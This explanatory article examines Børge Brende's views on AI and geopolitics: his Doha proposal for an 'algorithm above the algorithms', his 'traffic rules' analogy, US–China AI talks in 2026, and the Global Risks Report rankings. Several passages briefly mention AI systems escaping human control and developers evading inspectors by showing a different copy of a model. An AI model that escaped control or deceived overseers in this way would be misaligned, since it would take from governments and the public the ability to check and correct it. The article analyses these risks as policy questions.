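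Brende's claim about the most powerful nation goes further than the evidence supports. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more conditional in *The AI Balance of Power*, where he argues that AI's effect on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops. If models keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add data and computing power, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and transform relations between states. If progress slows, a lead in AI should matter less. Segal also points out that private laboratories hold much of the ability to build these models, and that governments need them as partners. Brende had spoken of "private superpowers" in 2024, but he left companies out of his forecast about nations.

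Brende did not name AI, its dangers or the US–China contest in his main speech at the opening of Davos on 20 January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Welcoming Remarks and Special Address* (2026), he said the world had invested $1.5 trillion in "new technologies" the year before and repeated his argument that these could drive growth. Larry Fink, who spoke next, brought up AI and its threat to office workers. Brende was hosting leaders from rival powers that morning, including China's vice-premier, so he had a diplomatic reason not to discuss who was winning, and the omission is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

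### The Doha Forum session

Brende made his best-known proposal about AI on 8 December 2024 at the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar. He was speaking in a session called "The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence" with Deemah Al Yahya, secretary-general of the Digital Cooperation Organization, and Jared Cohen, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute.

The Sociable's *WEF president calls for an algorithm to control other algorithms* (2024) quotes Brende as saying that China and the United States both knew generative AI was "the future superpower". He thought it could do a great deal of good, including the 10% rise in productivity, but that humans should be on top of the algorithms, not the other way round. "I think we need an agreement on the algorithm above the algorithms," he said, and then suggested "maybe an algorithm" to "control that the algorithms do work in the interest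 of humankind".

He also said AI had a power for good that nuclear weapons had never had, so the world should not lose its benefits while dealing with its dangers. He hoped the big players would have enough self-interest "to agree on some traffic rules".

Reports of the session differ on who cited two figures. The Sociable quotes Brende as saying that only 20% of Africans have internet access and that cybercrime could cost $10 trillion a year by 2025. The Qatar News Agency, in The Peninsula's *Experts at Doha Forum call for turning AI into tool* (2024), attributes the first figure to Al Yahya and the second to Cohen. It also reports that Cohen, not Brende, called on the United States and China to act together against cybercrime.

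The Sociable is more likely to be right about who spoke, because it gives the words in the first person and illustrates them with a still from the Forum's video, while the agency only paraphrases. Brende also raised cybercrime in other interviews. But two panellists may have used the same number, and the recording would be better evidence than either report. The reports do not conflict on the general point, since the agency also reports Brende as saying that poor countries lack the electricity and internet access to take part.

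### What could the "algorithm above the algorithms" be?

Brende's sentence first mentions an agreement, which suggests a treaty or at least a shared set of principles, and then "maybe" an algorithm that monitors AI systems. The Sociable's headline mentions only the algorithm.

His English adds to the uncertainty. The Norwegian verb *kontrollere* can mean "check" as well as "control", and "control that the algorithms do work" sounds like a literal translation of the Norwegian for "check that they work". If so, he wanted a program to inspect AI systems and report on them. If he meant a program that could overrule them, he was asking for much more, because whoever ran it would have power over every country's AI.

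In the most workable reading, governments agree on limits in a treaty and an inspection program checks that developers keep to them. The treaty would give inspectors a right of access to developers' systems, which they would otherwise lack, and the inspections would provide a way to catch cheating.

Neither report has Brende saying who would write the program, who would act on its findings or what would count as a violation. Each of these is difficult. China would not trust American code inside its data centres, and the United States would not trust Chinese code. A developer could show inspectors one copy of a model and run another elsewhere. A program cannot measure "the interest of humankind" until people have turned it into specific tests, and governments are most likely to disagree about those tests. Brende was speaking on a panel, so it would be unfair to expect a full design, but he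 stated an aim and left most of the policy to be worked out.

Brende more often used the phrase "traffic rules." By May 2023 he had told the news agency PTI that even a fragmented world needed such rules to stop AI's negative effects, according to Daily Excelsior's *WEF President pitches for 'win-win thinking' amid increased polarisation globally*. In December 2023 he asked listeners of a Foreign Policy podcast to imagine New York or Delhi without traffic rules, and said of common rules for AI, "we're not close to that."

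The comparison with traffic rules makes agreement look easier than it is. Some rules, such as driving on the right, need no enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them once everyone else complies. Speed limits need police because a driver who breaks them arrives sooner. Limits on AI are more like speed limits, and no higher authority can enforce them on the United States and China.

### Would self-interest be enough?

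Cybercrime is the best case for Brende's hope. Criminals steal from companies in both countries, and neither government gains when they do. At Doha, according to The Sociable, Brende said the two should agree that these losses are not a good use of money and stop them. The size of the losses is doubtful, since he had put them at $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year in the DNV interview, eight months before the $10 trillion figure. The argument still holds at either number because both countries would be better off with less crime.

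In 2026 the two governments found a common interest of this kind. After a summit in Beijing in May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals doesn't require either government to give up any of its own.

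But governments also carry out cyberattacks. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Donald Trump said that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi Jinping at the same summit and that Xi had talked about American attacks. A deal against criminal gangs would not cover these government operations, and it would do little to slow the race to build stronger models.

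That race is the main argument against Brende's hope. Suppose each government would most like to race alone, would least like to hold back while the other races, and would prefer that both hold back than that both race. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If Brende's forecast is right that the leader will be the most powerful nation of the century, each government has even more to gain from racing alone.

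In the DNV interview he described the same temptation, saying that with competition so fierce, countries might decide not to regulate because this would "create more opportunities". But he said this would "backfire seriously" and that world leaders had enough common sense to compete within limits. The claim that it would backfire, if true, answers the argument for not regulating. If a country that races ahead is likely to lose control of its own AI, racing alone is no longer the best outcome, and each side has a reason to hold back as long as the other does.

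But both leaders would have to believe it, and by September 2026 they did not appear to. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control. They would also need a way to catch each other cheating. Bård Standal, a lawyer at the Norwegian firm Schjødt, said in *KI-toppenes bremseplan møter et problem* (Resvoll, 2026) that the United States and China would always suspect each other of cheating and that global rules could take many years.

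Brende often cited nuclear weapons as proof that rivals can agree. He told DNV that after the Second World War there was consensus on preventing their spread, and that countries complied with strict rules for a long time. However, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested bombs before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and India, Pakistan and North Korea did so afterwards. AI models are also harder to track than nuclear material, which inspectors can count, because anyone who has a model's file can copy it.

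In the Foreign Policy podcast, Brende also suggested that if the great powers would not agree, the European Union could offer its AI rules to other countries and ask who wanted to join. No single state could then block the process. This is more practical than a deal among all countries, but it would not bind the United States or China unless they chose to join. It also falls short of his statement to DNV a few months later that the rules must apply to "all countries and not just a few".

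### What have the talks produced?

The United States and China have agreed on very little that limits AI. In November 2024, three weeks before the Doha session, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the closest the two countries have come to one of Brende's traffic rules, although the agreement includes no way to verify compliance.

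Most of the later steps came after Brende had left the Forum:

- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **September 2026:** The two sides held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
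- **25–26 September 2026:** After a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned another dialogue for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The incident channel resembles the military hotline Brende praised in 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed that their armed forces should be able to call each other in a crisis. A hotline can stop a mistake from becoming a conflict, but it does not restrict what either side builds. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models, but the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

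It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 24 November a commentary, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as upcoming and proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system, a topic closer to real rules. Officials had discussed making AI cooperation a result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparations for that summit of Asia-Pacific economies, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), but as a representative of the host country he had good reason to describe the talks that way.

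The United Nations has created institutions for AI but set no binding limits on it. Its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology, in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI, so they exclude the autonomous weapons that worried Brende most.

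### The dangers Brende named

Brende talked about AI's dangers more often in 2023 and 2024 than his later speeches on growth would suggest.

| Danger | When he raised it | How much he said |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | May 2023; April and December 2024 | A recurring worry, but with no account of how it would happen |
| Autonomous weapons | April 2024 | His "main concern"; he mentioned drones |
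| Cybercrime | April and December 2024; November 2025 | Estimates of the cost and a call for US–China action |
| Disinformation | Early 2024 | A threat to elections, which AI could also help to counter |
| Exclusion of poorer countries | December 2024 | Lack of electricity and internet access |

Brende's fullest comments are in the DNV interview. He said his main concern was "killer robots", and that algorithms could launch enormous numbers of attacks or escape human control. He called for applying the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious danger before its extent is certain. He said the situation was "like the Wild West" because no real global rules existed, and that this had to change "very soon".

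He was less consistent about how dangerous AI could become. Early in that interview he said AI could almost have "nuclear weapon power if it gets out of control". Later he said, "I'm not comparing AI with nuclear weapons." He seems to have meant that both need similar controls, though AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has peaceful uses.

Brende therefore took extreme risks seriously by May 2023 at the latest. In January 2024 he told Economy Middle East (2024) that AI carried "grave risks", and quoted the UN secretary-general's warning of damage "on an unimaginable scale". He presented the Forum's AI Governance Alliance as part of the response. He did not explain in these interviews why a developer might lose control of an AI system, or what would prevent it.

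At Davos in 2026, the heads of two AI companies discussed that problem in more depth than Brende did. In a podcast transcript from the World Economic Forum (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asks how people will control systems that act on their own and are smarter than any human. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks that researchers could solve the technical problem if they had enough time and worked together, but that a race between projects would make safety much harder. This gives a reason for Brende's claim that refusing to regulate would backfire, because competition leaves less time for safety work.

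By then Brende was speaking mainly about investment, but he still talked about risk. In a short, undated video from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, *AI Can Transform Humanity, But Misuse Is the Real Threat*, he warns of misuse ranging from disinformation to lethal weapons. NDTV calls him president and CEO, so the video probably dates from his last year or so in the job.

Brende's concern for poorer countries was more practical. Speaking at Doha about people without internet access, he asked, "How can you then be part of this revolution?" Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more hopeful at Davos in 2026. He argued that AI would probably narrow the gap because people can use it without learning to program. His argument applies only to people who are already online, and he also told developing countries to build infrastructure.

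Poorer countries have since become part of the rivalry. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Brende had already said in 2023 that big powers were courting smaller ones much as they did in the Cold War. Such partnerships could give poorer countries the access he wanted for them, though probably on terms that suit the power offering it.

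### How the Global Risks Reports rank AI

The Forum's *Global Risks Report*, published every January, ranks risks by how severe experts think they would be over the next two years and the next ten. The 2024 to 2026 editions each surveyed about 900 to 1,500 experts from business, government, universities and civil society. The rankings do not estimate how likely a disaster is, and they are not Brende's own.

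| Edition | Misinformation and disinformation, two years | Harmful effects of AI, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1st | 6th |
| 2025 | 1st | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 5th |

The experts surveyed for the 2026 Global Risks Report saw AI mainly as a long-term danger. They ranked its harmful effects 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. They ranked misinformation separately, although AI can make it worse.

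Brende cited the 2024 survey result in CorD Magazine's *We Can Still Create Miracles* and linked it to the elections due that year in about 40 countries. He said AI could create and spread false information but could also help governments and civil society detect it. When DNV asked for his own view a few months later, he named autonomous weapons and loss of control as dangers. He wanted global rules for them very soon, while the survey's respondents placed these dangers mostly in the following decade.
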